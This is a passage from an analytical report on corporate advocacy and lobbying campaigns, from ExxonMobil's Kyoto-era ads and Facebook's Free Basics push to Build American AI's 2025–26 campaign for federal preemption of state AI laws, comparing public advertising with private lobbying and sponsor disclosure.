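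ExxonMobil also paid Kimberly Neuendorf, an expert on content analysis at Cleveland State University, to review the study. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, she objected that Supran and Oreskes had coded the documents themselves after Oreskes had publicly accused the company of misleading people. Independent coders would have been better. The two separately coded a sample of 36 documents and agreed on 89% of the overall positions, but people who share an opinion can make the same mistakes. Supran and Oreskes did publish the quotations behind their coding, and Swarup did not contest their reading of any of the 187 documents.

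### The 1997 campaign against the Kyoto Protocol

Mobil's nine advertorials of 1997 were part of a larger effort by American industry to fight the climate treaty that governments were due to negotiate in Kyoto, Japan, that December. The treaty was to set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions from developed countries. Industry opposed it largely through joint organisations, and two of these were the Global Climate Coalition and the Global Climate Information Project. The Coalition contested climate science and commissioned economic studies to support its case, as Brulle (2022) recounts in *Advocating inaction*. Trade associations set up the Information Project in 1997 to advertise against the treaty, with a budget that press reports put at about $13 million. It hired the agency behind "Harry and Louise", the commercials that had helped to defeat President Clinton's health reform a few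 years earlier, according to SourceWatch's *Global Climate Information Project*.

The Climate Investigations Center's *Global Climate Information Project ClimateFacts.org 1997 TV Ads* reproduces the scripts of two thirty-second commercials. In one, a man filling his tank hears that the treaty could raise petrol prices by fifty cents a gallon while China, India and Mexico are exempt. In the other, a hand cuts up a world map until the United States is almost alone. Both end with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work."

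The commercials, like the tobacco industry's the following year, focused on costs to ordinary people and did not mention the science. On its website, the group told visitors that "the science still is not in". The Global Climate Coalition helped sponsor the campaign, although its own 1995 primer had dismissed the contrarian case.

The commercials' central claim, that the draft treaty exempted 132 of 166 countries from binding cuts, was true. But the sponsors left out the reason, which was that rich countries had produced most past emissions and had agreed in 1992 to act first.

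Viewers could not easily tell who was behind the campaign. Its website listed 35 sponsors, including the American Petroleum Institute, the National Mining Association and the main lobby for electric utilities. The commercials credited "over 30 organizations" on screen but named only seven, among them a farmers' union, a carpenters' union, a seniors' group and the National Black Chamber of Commerce. None of the seven represented oil, coal or electricity companies. Another 1997 advertisement listed only trade associations as sponsors, and Climate Files' *1997 Newspaper Advertisements by ClimateFacts.org, Global Climate Coalition, trade associations and unions* says it is unclear who led the effort or paid for it.

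The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. The advertising probably had little effect on that outcome, because the Senate, which must approve treaties, already agreed with the sponsors' argument. In July 1997, before the campaign began, it had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

### The carbon dividend plan

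From about 2005, ExxonMobil gradually stopped disputing climate science in its advertorials. It accepted the problem mostly by implication, in columns about energy efficiency and new technology, and repeatedly used the word "risk". Supran and Oreskes (2021) argue in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* that this language, along with an emphasis on consumer "demand" for energy, presented fossil fuel companies as saviours. The company also needed a policy it could publicly support. In January 2009, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said he would prefer a carbon tax to the system of tradable emission permits that Congress was preparing to consider.

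A detailed proposal for such a tax appeared in February 2017. James Baker and George Shultz, both former Republican secretaries of state, published it with several economists and business figures, and the Climate Leadership Council began to promote it. The main terms were:

- a federal tax on carbon dioxide that would start at $40 a ton and rise over time
- a dividend that would return the proceeds to the public in equal shares, worth about $2,000 in the first year for a family of four
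- a charge on imports from countries without a comparable carbon price
- repeal of the Clean Power Plan, which limited emissions from power stations, and a gradual end to much of the Environmental Protection Agency's authority over carbon dioxide
- an end to federal and state lawsuits that sought to hold companies liable for their emissions

ExxonMobil, BP and Shell joined as founding members later that year, as did companies with little stake in oil and environmental groups such as the World Resources Institute (WRI). WRI (2021) said it joined because it saw a price on carbon as a key part of a fair and efficient climate policy. In 2019 more than 3,000 American economists signed a statement in favour of a carbon tax with equal dividends, arguing that it would cut emissions more cheaply than separate rules. Because the rich use more energy than the poor, most low-income households would receive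 more in dividends than they paid in higher prices.

The oil companies had their own reasons to like the plan. A tax of $40 a ton would add about 36 cents to a gallon of petrol, most of which drivers would pay. It would hit coal much harder than natural gas, which ExxonMobil also sells. The plan would also replace changing regulations with one predictable price. Some AI companies now propose a similar bargain, accepting a federal standard in exchange for preemption of state laws.

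Protection from lawsuits was the most valuable term for oil companies and the hardest to defend as climate policy. It became more valuable in 2017, when San Francisco, Oakland and other local governments began suing the companies for part of the cost of damage from fires, storms and rising seas. Later cases cited Supran and Oreskes as evidence that ExxonMobil had misled the public. The immunity would have protected the companies from the consequences of their earlier advertising. The Council dropped this protection in September 2019, and by then was proposing that the tax rise by 5% a year above inflation.

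ExxonMobil stayed in the Council after the Council dropped the immunity from its plan. This counts in the company's favour, since a company that wanted only the immunity would have had no reason to stay. But ExxonMobil gave up little by accepting the change, because Congress was nowhere near passing the plan with or without the immunity.

A separate organisation, Americans for Carbon Dividends, did the campaigning. Two former senators, the Republican Trent Lott and the Democrat John Breaux, led it from 2018. In October of that year, ExxonMobil pledged the group $1 million over two years. Newspapers treated the pledge as a milestone for an oil company, though ExxonMobil was then spending around $10 million a year on federal lobbying. The pledge came less than three months after the House of Representatives voted 229 to 180 for a resolution condemning a carbon tax as harmful to the economy.

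### The 2021 recording

In 2021 Greenpeace UK activists posed as headhunters to interview Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington, over Zoom, and released the recording at the end of June. Lavery reports in *ExxonMobil suspended from Climate Leadership Council over doubts about commitment* that McCoy said there was no appetite for a carbon tax and called it a "nonstarter". He added that "the cynical side of me" already knew that, "but it gives us a talking point". McCoy and a former colleague, Dan Easley, also described how they had worked to get climate measures removed from President Biden's infrastructure legislation.

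ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, condemned the comments and said they did not represent the company's position. On 6 August the Council suspended ExxonMobil from both the Council and Americans for Carbon Dividends, according to Reuters (2021). The company called the decision "disappointing and counterproductive" and said it would continue to promote carbon pricing, as Argus Media's *ExxonMobil suspended from climate group* reported.

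McCoy thought he was talking to a recruiter, so he may have exaggerated his own cunning. He also didn't set the company's policy, and Woods may have sincerely favoured the tax. But McCoy's job was to lobby Congress for the company's priorities, so he was well placed to know whether the carbon tax was one of them.

### Comparing the lobbying with the advertising

Americans for Carbon Dividends could have told the public only the truth about its plan, and the plan could have been good policy, while ExxonMobil made no serious effort to get it passed. A company gives up almost nothing by publicly supporting a bill that cannot pass, and it can then oppose each bill that might pass by saying it prefers something better. The case therefore suggests testing whether a company that advertises a regulatory proposal also puts its private lobbying effort into that proposal.

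The available evidence suggests that ExxonMobil did little to advance the carbon tax it publicly supported. Its best-known lobbyist on the subject called the tax a talking point and described active work only against other climate measures. *Exxon's snake oil*, in the Columbia Journalism Review, reported at least $2.3 million in payments since 2007 to lobbyists and members of Congress who opposed climate legislation, more than twice the company's pledge to Americans for Carbon Dividends. The comparison is rough because the payments cover a longer period and companies support politicians for many reasons.

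In November 2018, voters in Washington state rejected a carbon fee that would have started at $15 a ton, well under half the rate in the Council's plan. BP, a founding member of the Council, spent about $13 million opposing it. The company objected that the fee exempted some large polluters and would not replace other state climate rules. The plan BP had endorsed did differ on both points, which suggests that relief from regulation mattered more to BP than a price on carbon.

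Philip Morris would have passed this test, because its lobbyists worked hard for the FDA regulation it endorsed in public. It deceived the public about the terms, such as the preemption clause that it defended in private but left out of its white paper. A company's lobbying therefore has to match its advertising in content as well as effort.

Outsiders can seldom check whether a company lobbied for a policy it advertised, or how hard. Federal law requires companies to report how much they spend on lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but not which side they take or how they divide the money between bills. If ExxonMobil had listed a carbon tax bill in its reports, readers could not have told whether McCoy had worked on it for a year or mentioned it once.

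## How internet companies took regulatory proposals to the public

Mobil had to buy newspaper space to put its opinions before the public. When a regulator threatened one of Facebook's services in India in 2015, Facebook could show a message to each of its 130 million Indian users when they logged in. Uber, Lyft and DoorDash soon took a regulatory dispute to California voters by paying to put their own proposed law on the ballot. Facebook later paid for national advertising in the United States, in its own name and through a separate group.

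### Free Basics in India

Free Basics gave people without a data plan free access on their phones to a small set of websites that Facebook chose. Facebook launched it in India in February 2015 under the name Internet.org, in partnership with the phone company Reliance, initially with Facebook and 36 other sites. Reliance covered the cost, hoping users would later pay for the full internet. Facebook presented the scheme as philanthropy, but it was also a plan for growth. Gulf News' *Inside story of Facebook’s biggest setback* describes an internal projection that India would supply more than 30% of the new users Facebook hoped to add worldwide by 2020.

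Critics said the service violated net neutrality, the principle that phone companies and internet providers should treat all websites alike. A job site inside the free package, for example, would have an advantage over competitors outside it. On 9 December 2015 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) asked the public whether phone companies should be allowed to charge different prices for different websites. None of the questions in its paper were about Free Basics, but a ban on such pricing would end the service.

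Facebook bought billboards and full-page newspaper advertisements and sent text messages. It also publicised a number that people could ring and hang up on, which automatically sent TRAI a message of support, according to AFP's *Facebook in India row over Internet access for the poor* (2015). One billboard showed a farmer called Ganesh, who had supposedly doubled his crop yield with techniques he learned through Free Basics. By 30 December, Facebook had spent at least 250 million rupees on print and outdoor advertising, according to exchange4media's *Facebook spends around Rs 25 crore on Free Basics* (2015). The business newspaper Mint later estimated that the whole campaign cost about 3 billion rupees, or roughly $45 million, according to Scroll.in's *Facebook spent Rs 300 crore on Free Basics ads in India*.

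Users who logged in to Facebook saw a warning that Free Basics could be banned within weeks, above a large purple button for emailing the regulator, TRAI. Many complained that Facebook told their friends they had written to TRAI when they had only lingered on the page. One user said that the supporters Facebook listed included an uncle who had been dead for two years.

TRAI received about 2.4 million comments, which its *Comments received from the stakeholders towards the Consultation Paper* (2016) sorts by origin. More than 1.35 million came through supportfreebasics.in. These were identical and identified their senders only by mobile number. Another 544,000 came through Facebook's own mail system. Most of these supported Free Basics without answering TRAI's questions, and TRAI mentioned only one exception. Facebook said 16 million people had written, far more than TRAI counted.

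Facebook's opponents used form letters too. About 484,000 comments came through Save the Internet and similar forums, and TRAI noted that they were almost identical, though most did address TRAI's questions. TRAI wanted arguments about pricing, but the comments Facebook sent were closer to a petition for a product. According to Gulf News, TRAI doubted that Facebook's supporters were "making informed decisions".

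The Advertising Standards Council, the Indian advertising industry's self-regulatory body, upheld complaints against the campaign in January 2016. It found the claim that Free Basics was "at risk of being banned" misleading by exaggeration, according to exchange4media's *ASCI upholds complaints against Facebook, Coca-Cola & Airtel among others* (2016). That finding was harsh, since the ban came within weeks. The council had a stronger case against the claim that Ganesh had doubled his crop yield, because Facebook's evidence for it was an interview with him.

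On 8 February 2016 TRAI barred phone companies from charging different prices based on the content people accessed. TRAI's *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* also banned agreements that had this effect, and set a fine of 50,000 rupees a day, up to 5 million. The rule made an exception for emergency services. In its announcement, TRAI (2016) said that a general ban would give companies more certainty than case-by-case decisions. Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India a few days later, as Business Standard's *Facebook shuts down Free Basics in India* reported.

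The ban had a drawback. CFR's *India Takes Step Toward Net Neutrality, Ignores Millions Unconnected* objected that poor people were using the text-only version of Facebook as a cheap substitute for calls and text messages. TRAI acknowledged that such schemes might bring people online. But it worried that phone companies would shape what new users knew of the world, and it asked how people who couldn't afford data would ever move on to the full internet. Facebook answered that 40% of users bought a full data plan within a month, but it refused to release the details, so nobody could check the figure.

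In its advertisements, Facebook appealed to "digital equality" and asked Indians to save Free Basics, but it proposed no rule and did not explain how TRAI should treat other companies' pricing schemes. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, was willing to negotiate the terms in private. A former executive of NASSCOM, the software industry's lobby group, said Zuckerberg had offered to let the group choose the sites on Free Basics. NASSCOM had supported net neutrality, but it then asked TRAI for an exception that would have covered the service.

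### Proposition 22 in California

The companies behind Proposition 22 published their proposal in full because it was written as a law. In September 2019, California enacted Assembly Bill 5, which required companies to treat more of their workers as employees, with overtime pay, workers' compensation and other benefits. Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart and Postmates responded with a ballot measure to exempt themselves by defining their drivers as independent contractors, according to KQED's *Proposition 22 Passes, Locking In Sub-Employee Status for Gig Workers*. In return, drivers would get an hourly wage guarantee, health care subsidies and accident insurance, though the mostly union-backed opposition said the measure denied drivers real protections.

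Records from the California Secretary of State (2020) show that Uber, Lyft and DoorDash gave $30 million each between 28 and 30 October 2019, a year before the vote on Proposition 22. On 4 September 2020, Uber, Lyft and Instacart added $17.5 million each. Ballotpedia's *California voters approve Prop 22, define rideshare drivers as independent contractors* (2020) gives totals of $202.9 million in support and $19.7 million against, which made this the most expensive ballot measure campaign in the state's history at the time.

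The companies stood to gain a great deal. LAist reported that California's Legislative Analyst, a nonpartisan adviser to the legislature, assumed they would spend less on their workers, cut prices for customers and see their share prices rise. The main dispute was whether drivers would gain too. The companies said drivers preferred independence by four to one.

Voters approved the measure by 58% to 42% in the election-night count. Supporters' ten-to-one funding advantage must have helped, but it may not fully explain the result, since many voters used these services and had their own reasons to want low prices.

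Proposition 22 also requires a seven-eighths majority in each chamber of the legislature for any amendment, according to Built In's *Prop 22 Passes Following Big Push From Gig Economy Companies*. Six members of the 40-seat state Senate can therefore block a change. Ordinary legislation needs only a simple majority, so the ballot measure gave the companies much stronger protection than lobbying for a bill could have.

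In August 2021 a county judge ruled Proposition 22 unconstitutional, partly because it limited the legislature's powers. An appeals court reversed most of that ruling in March 2023, according to Ballotpedia's *California App Based Drivers Regulations Initiative (2020)*. The court struck down only a provision that required a seven-eighths majority for laws on collective bargaining. The California Supreme Court upheld the measure in July 2024. OpenAI later used the same ballot process for its measure on children and chatbots.

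### Facebook's advertisements for "updated internet regulations"

From about 2020, Facebook ran national advertising in its own name that asked for regulation. "It's been 25 years since comprehensive internet regulations were passed," one version read. "It's time for an update." The Markup's *What Does Facebook Mean When It Says It Supports “Internet Regulations”?* (2021) reports that the ads appeared on television and in podcasts, and that a technology policy researcher in Washington found one on a key-copying machine in a supermarket. The Markup also collected data from the Facebook feeds of about 1,800 volunteers. Where that data showed ideological targeting, Facebook had aimed the ad largely at people likely to engage with liberal political content.

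Facebook aimed its advertising particularly at people who write laws. Tech Transparency Project's *Facebook Launches P.R. Blitz Ahead of Zuckerberg Testimony* counted 56 of its sponsored messages in ten Washington newsletters between 1 February and 5 March 2021, at least one every working day. Zuckerberg was due to testify to the House of Representatives on 25 March. People who searched Google for "Facebook antitrust" also saw ads for Facebook's page on updated rules.

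The Internet Governance Project called the ads' account of history false. It said Congress had passed a sweeping reform of telecommunications in 1996, but no comprehensive regulation of the internet, and it rejected the claim that little had happened since. Facebook's own fact sheet, *The Internet Needs New Rules*, mentions a federal law against online sex trafficking that the company supported in 2018.

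The ads gave no details, but they linked to a page that did. The most important proposal concerned Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Zuckerberg (2021), in *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, suggested that Congress make part of this protection conditional:

- Platforms would have to show that they had adequate systems for finding and removing unlawful content.
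- A platform would not be liable if a particular item slipped through.
- A third party could define an adequate system, in proportion to the platform's size.
- The definition would leave out unrelated matters such as encryption and changes to privacy.

Facebook could have met these conditions easily. It already had a large moderation system, and The Markup found that it did most of what its policy documents recommended, such as publishing its content rules and hearing users' appeals. A smaller competitor would have had to build such a system or risk lawsuits over its users' posts. In *Wyden Statement Mark Zuckerberg’s Proposal to Roll Back Section 230*, Senator Ron Wyden, who helped write Section 230, said the change would "cement Facebook's position as the dominant social media company". The EFF, a digital rights group, likewise accused Zuckerberg of asking Congress to ensure that Facebook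 never faced serious competition.

This criticism leaves out the "exceptions for smaller companies" that Facebook promised in its fact sheet, which would have spared a new start-up most of the burden. The exceptions would have helped less if a rival had grown past the size limit but was still much smaller than Facebook. Their effect would have depended largely on where Congress set that limit, and the proposal gave no number. Aaron Mackey, a lawyer at the EFF, was concerned instead that rules built around Facebook's practices would push every growing platform to work like Facebook, including sites run by communities or individuals who didn't want to.

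Facebook's proposals also left out limits on the targeted advertising that earned its money, and new antitrust law, which was then the main threat to it in Congress. It did ask for uniform federal privacy protections, arguing that differing state laws confused consumers and created uncertainty for businesses. AI companies now make a similar argument for preempting state laws.

Facebook also appears to have done little in private to support the rules it advertised. Senator Mark Warner, who sponsored several bills on technology companies, told The Markup that Facebook knew how to get a bill passed but that its "proactive engagement" had been limited. He added that the company was still funding groups that worked to undermine regulation. Facebook publicly endorsed the Honest Ads Act, a bill to make online political advertising more transparent, but Quartz reported that it had lobbied against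 the bill in private.

In late May 2022 the company, by then called Meta, spent $2.7 million on new ads about its own safety and privacy measures. AdImpact's *Internet Regulation Campaign Spending Analysis* noted that the ads no longer called for regulation. Congress was still debating how to reform Section 230 in March 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* (2026).

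### American Edge

Facebook also paid for a campaign by a group called American Edge, which placed 35 messages in the same newsletters during the same five weeks of early 2021. The group warned that the United States could lose its lead in technology to countries such as China.

American Edge is a 501(c)(4) group, so it does not have to name its donors. Its first tax return showed a single anonymous gift of $4 million, and a later one showed a gift of $34 million. Facebook confirmed in 2020 that it had contributed but did not say how much. A person who works with the group told CNBC that both gifts came entirely from Facebook, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta Bankrolled Influential Anti-Antitrust Lobbying Group* and Newsio's repost of the CNBC report. The two gifts add up to the $38 million that Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* attributes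 to Meta.

The group received another $47.5 million in the 2021–22 fiscal year, from a source that Transformer could not identify. Cause IQ, a database of non-profit tax filings, lists a further $31.9 million for the year to October 2023. That brings the total to about $117 million over four years, of which outsiders can trace only a third to Meta. Meta may well have given much of the rest, but the tax returns don't show whether it did.

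American Edge's first advertisement, in August 2020, had no policy content and ended with the line "Technology is keeping America connected." A year later, after a House committee approved a package of antitrust bills, the group began asking viewers to act. In a new commercial showing the flags of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, it warned that "overreaching bills" would strengthen America's adversaries, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust*. The investigation found at least $5.4 million of ad placements, including nearly $3 million on television in 2021.

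The group also had 24 member organisations, which made its campaign look like a coalition. It paid eight of them grants of $7,500 to $25,000 in 2020, and Facebook gave money directly to at least four others. One of the eight was the National Black Chamber of Commerce, which had also lent its name to the commercials against the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The chamber's president wrote two articles in February 2021 arguing that technology platforms were vital to Black-owned businesses. The grants were small and the members may have believed what they wrote, but readers would have assumed the members were independent.

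One of Facebook's two campaigns supported new rules on privacy, elections, data portability and Section 230, while the other attacked antitrust bills. The campaigns did not strictly contradict each other, since Facebook had never said it supported the antitrust bills. But someone who saw only the ads with Facebook's name on them would have overestimated how much regulation the company was willing to accept.

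In 2024 American Edge began campaigning on AI regulation. Between February and June it spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads, which reached 6 to 7.5 million people, according to Transformer's analysis of Meta's public ad library. The ads argued that regulation would hurt small businesses and let China overtake the United States. One called AI regulation "pro-China legislation", and others said the group needed 100 letters that day. Readers could send their representatives a template letter opposing "anti-innovation legislation".

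The ads and the letter did not identify a bill, so readers could not look up what the legislation would do, and legislators who received the letter could not tell which vote it was about. Under the Treasury test for charities, ads like these would probably not count as grassroots lobbying, even though they asked people to write to Congress, because they did not refer to specific legislation.

Meta, which developed the Llama models, had an obvious interest in the subject, and its executives had publicly opposed major proposals to regulate AI. Meta did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. Doug Kelly, American Edge's chief executive, said the campaign was about the Chinese threat to America's technological edge. Meta also spent money on the 2026 elections.

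### What a viewer could find out

| Campaign | Who paid | What was proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Free Basics | Clear: the ads carried Facebook's name | No text: the ads defended a product |
| Proposition 22 | Clear: the state published the contributions, and its law requires such ads to name their largest funders | The complete text of a law |
| Facebook's regulation ads | Clear: the ads carried Facebook's name | A linked page of principles, with support for a few existing bills |
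| American Edge | Hidden: the ads carried only the group's name | No text, and the AI ads named no bill |

Facebook paid for at least three of these campaigns. It used its own name when it was offering free access or welcoming new rules, and worked through a separate group when it wanted to stop legislation. People discount a company's objections to a bill that would restrict it, so a company has the most reason to leave its name off ads opposing such a bill. Those are also the ads where knowing the sponsor is most useful to viewers.

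Proposition 22 was the most open of the four campaigns, and it gave its sponsors the most durable advantage. Anyone could learn who was paying for it and read every clause. But voters had to accept or reject the whole measure, so they could not vote for the wage guarantee without also voting for the seven-eighths rule.

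## Build American AI and the campaign for a single federal rule

Build American AI, like American Edge, is a 501(c)(4) group that advertises on technology policy. The super PAC Leading the Future set it up in October 2025 to run issue advertising while the super PAC concentrated on elections. A person familiar with the plans told Axios that the group would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring. It campaigned for Congress to preempt state AI laws with uniform national rules, which AI companies and their investors wanted because they feared that individual states would overregulate.

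### Who paid

The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025 with $100 million to support politicians friendly to AI, according to Fortune (2025). Republican strategist Zac Moffatt and Democratic strategist Josh Vlasto run it. Four people gave nearly all of the $75.1 million it has reported. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on federal filings. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to the super PAC's partisan affiliates, and a company of Joe Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded the software firm Palantir, gave them $250,000.

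Most of Build American AI's donors are secret. The only confirmed donor is the super PAC Leading the Future, and reports differ on how much it gave in 2025. NOTUS put the figure at $5 million, and Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* put it at $500,000. The smaller figure is more plausible, because Leading the Future raised $50.3 million in 2025 and ended the year with $39.3 million. It had therefore spent about $11 million, of which $10 million went to its two partisan affiliates, leaving about $1 million for everything else.

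Build American AI had about $50 million in cash by the end of August 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Leading the Future had roughly that much left at the end of March, according to Transformer, but it also had to fund its election-year campaigning. Much of Build American AI's money therefore probably came from donors the public cannot identify. The network claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025, far more than its super PACs had reported. The difference may be pledges, undisclosed donations to Build American AI, or both.

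### Brockman's money and OpenAI's

Brockman has described his donation as personal. On 1 June 2026, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that the company had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. It did not directly say why, but elsewhere in the post it called AI policy "too consequential to be treated as just another front in partisan politics". It promised to argue for its policies in its own name and added, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

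Besides Brockman's donation, OpenAI was linked to the network through its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, who had advised on the creation of both Leading the Future and Build American AI. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that people in AI policy believed he had picked Vlasto to help run the super PAC. Neither organisation denied this when asked. OpenAI says Lehane was only consulted at the start.

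In May 2026 Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, told Transformer by text that OpenAI was one of four entities that funded his project. He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman's money, which reached his group through the super PAC. Outsiders can't check, because the group's donor list is private.

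The federal filings list Andreessen's and Horowitz's gifts as personal too. The distinction between personal and company money matters less in their case because they run Andreessen Horowitz, which has long argued against state AI laws. Brockman, by contrast, is one of several executives at a company whose staff disagreed with him. Leading the Future had said Brockman and his wife would give $50 million in total, half of it in 2026, but they never gave the second half. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) describes a June message in which Brockman told employees that he had no plans to give more and that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". Some OpenAI employees announced in July that together they would give over $200,000 to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

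### The advertisements

On 24 November 2025 the network launched a $10 million campaign of television, digital and social media advertising for a national AI policy. It also planned to generate 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices that week, according to CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). At the time, Republicans in Congress were planning to insert preemption into a must-pass spending bill, and the White House was drafting an executive order against state AI laws.

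The attempt in Congress failed. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December that made some federal broadband money conditional on states not enforcing AI laws the administration considered onerous. But a president cannot repeal state laws, and Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that favours a unified standard, told S&P Global (2025) that "only Congress can actually enact one". Build American AI still needed Congress to pass a law, so it set out to show legislators that voters supported its position.

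Its next ads mainly asked people to enter their contact details to help the American AI industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home". Transformer estimated from Google's and Meta's public advertising data that these ads had cost $500,000 to $600,000 and had been viewed 10 to 12 million times by the beginning of March 2026. By then the group was claiming more than 500,000 "grassroots advocates", so each name had cost it about a dollar. Leamer's group told Axios that these people were calling congressional offices, signing petitions and sending letters (*AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters*, 2026).

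The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had used a similar method when it created Stand With Crypto, a group that signed up supporters, graded politicians and organised visits to the Capitol. Transformer argues that this helped make the demands of a few executives look like the wishes of a "crypto voter", even though few of those who signed up became active. Build American AI's supporters are probably real people too, but a name on a list is poor evidence that someone understands preemption or cares about it. The Indian regulator found a similar problem with Facebook's form letters.

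Later ads asked people to sign a letter to Congress. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) quotes several of them from Meta's ad library. The letter demanded a "comprehensive national AI plan", with investment in the power grid and chipmaking and "a unified approach to how this technology is adopted". An ad from August 2026 contained the line "When AI rules vary from state to state, innovation grinds to a halt." Others paired stock photographs of young Black professionals with the promise of "a more inclusive economy".

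The network also promoted its messages through paid influencers on TikTok and Instagram, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED in spring 2026. According to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the large technology companies, the network's vendors sought left-of-centre influencers with audiences interested in lifestyle and family, and viewers were not told who was paying. Some of the posts warned about China, and the agency that ran the campaign said it reported directly to Vlasto. In June, days after OpenAI had criticised "tactics like astroturfing" (campaigns that imitate spontaneous public support), Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

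### What the group wanted Congress to do

Build American AI has never set out in detail what a national standard should require, according to Transformer. In its ads, the group told viewers that "Congress must act now" or asked them to support "President Trump's call for a national standard". Someone who wanted stricter rules could have signed up in good faith. Apart from the privacy policy, Transformer found only one mention of regulation on the group's website, in a template letter to legislators that proposed to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

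Two letters that Leamer signed alongside dozens of free-market and industry groups are more informative. The first, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), was sent on 28 January and asked Congress to block "certain" state AI laws temporarily while it developed a national framework. The signatories did not name the laws or specify how long the block should last.

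The second letter, which Independent Women (2026) published on 24 March, urged Congress to adopt a framework that the White House had released four days earlier. This endorsement gives the best indication of which state laws the group wanted to displace. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) lists three kinds:

- laws that regulate the development of AI
- laws that restrict the use of AI for activities that are otherwise legal
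- laws that penalise developers when other people use their systems illegally

States would keep their general police powers and their control over zoning. The signatories of the March letter also wanted states to keep enforcing child protection, fraud and consumer protection laws. In return, Congress would write a "minimally burdensome" national standard, but the framework left most of the standard's content undecided. Leamer told The Daily Signal that this was intentional.

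Viewers could learn from the ads that the group disliked differing state rules, but not that its preferred framework would probably override much of New York's RAISE Act, or what would replace it. There was also reason to doubt that a strong replacement was the aim. Ecarma recounts that in 2025, before Build American AI existed, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That proposal, which the Senate rejected, contained no federal standard.

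### Its position since the spring of 2026

The network became friendlier to some state laws in the spring. Build American AI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois AI safety bill, after the legislature had passed it, and Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act. The super PAC had spent about $8 million opposing Alex Bores, the law's sponsor, largely because he had wanted a stronger version. OpenAI had just made a similar change and now hoped that the Illinois, New York and California laws would become the model for a federal one. Andreessen Horowitz does not seem to have changed its position, since another group it backs opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. Transformer concluded that Leading the Future was trying to satisfy two funders who disagreed, although OpenAI denies funding it.

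On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, the target of the Massachusetts ads described earlier, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft came closer than the White House framework to the bargain that Build American AI had advertised. It would set federal rules on transparency and audits and, for three years, preempt state laws on AI development, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). States could still regulate how people and businesses used AI. A document from Trahan's office listed California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarking AI output among the rules affected, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026).

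Build American AI does not appear to have taken a public position on the draft. In July, Vlasto told CNBC that Leading the Future wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework" and denied that it opposed state laws, citing its support for New York's RAISE Act. These positions are compatible if all the states adopt the same rules or Congress makes the New York law the national rule. But the August ad about rules that "vary from state to state" did not mention any state law the group supported.

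At the end of August the group turned to data centres, which had become unpopular with voters. It announced a multimillion-dollar campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, which it planned to expand as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027. The group had spent its first year asking Congress to restrain the states, but it now recommended that they follow the approach of Texas, which requires data centre companies to pay for their own infrastructure.

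### Fifty rulebooks or none

Supporters of preemption argue mainly that complying with many different laws is expensive. The January signatories wrote that large firms may be able to afford this but start-ups cannot, so a patchwork of state rules protects the biggest companies from competition. In *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce likewise welcomed the White House framework as a way to give "businesses of all sizes" clarity.

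The reasoning is sound, because a company with ten employees has to read a law as carefully as one with ten thousand. But the argument applies much better to some laws than to others. The RAISE Act covers only the largest AI companies, so it costs a small start-up nothing. Small businesses are more likely to be affected by state rules such as those on AI in hiring, which the House draft would leave in place. Andreessen Horowitz also has a financial interest in the argument, since it invests in young companies.

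The January signatories also complained that a few states might set the rules for the whole country. This objection is fair on democratic grounds, since a voter in Ohio has no say in California's laws, but it undercuts the warning about fifty different regimes. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) notes that Illinois built on the California and New York laws, and argues that the states are more likely to converge on a common standard than to produce a patchwork. This is truer of safety rules for large developers than of AI law as a whole. Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes states also legislating on children's chatbots and employers' use of AI.

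Both letters warned that the United States could fall behind its competitors, and the March letter named China. They offered little evidence. The March letter credited Trump's policies with nearly $3 trillion of AI investment and with keeping the United States in the lead, during a period when states were passing the laws that supposedly discouraged investment.

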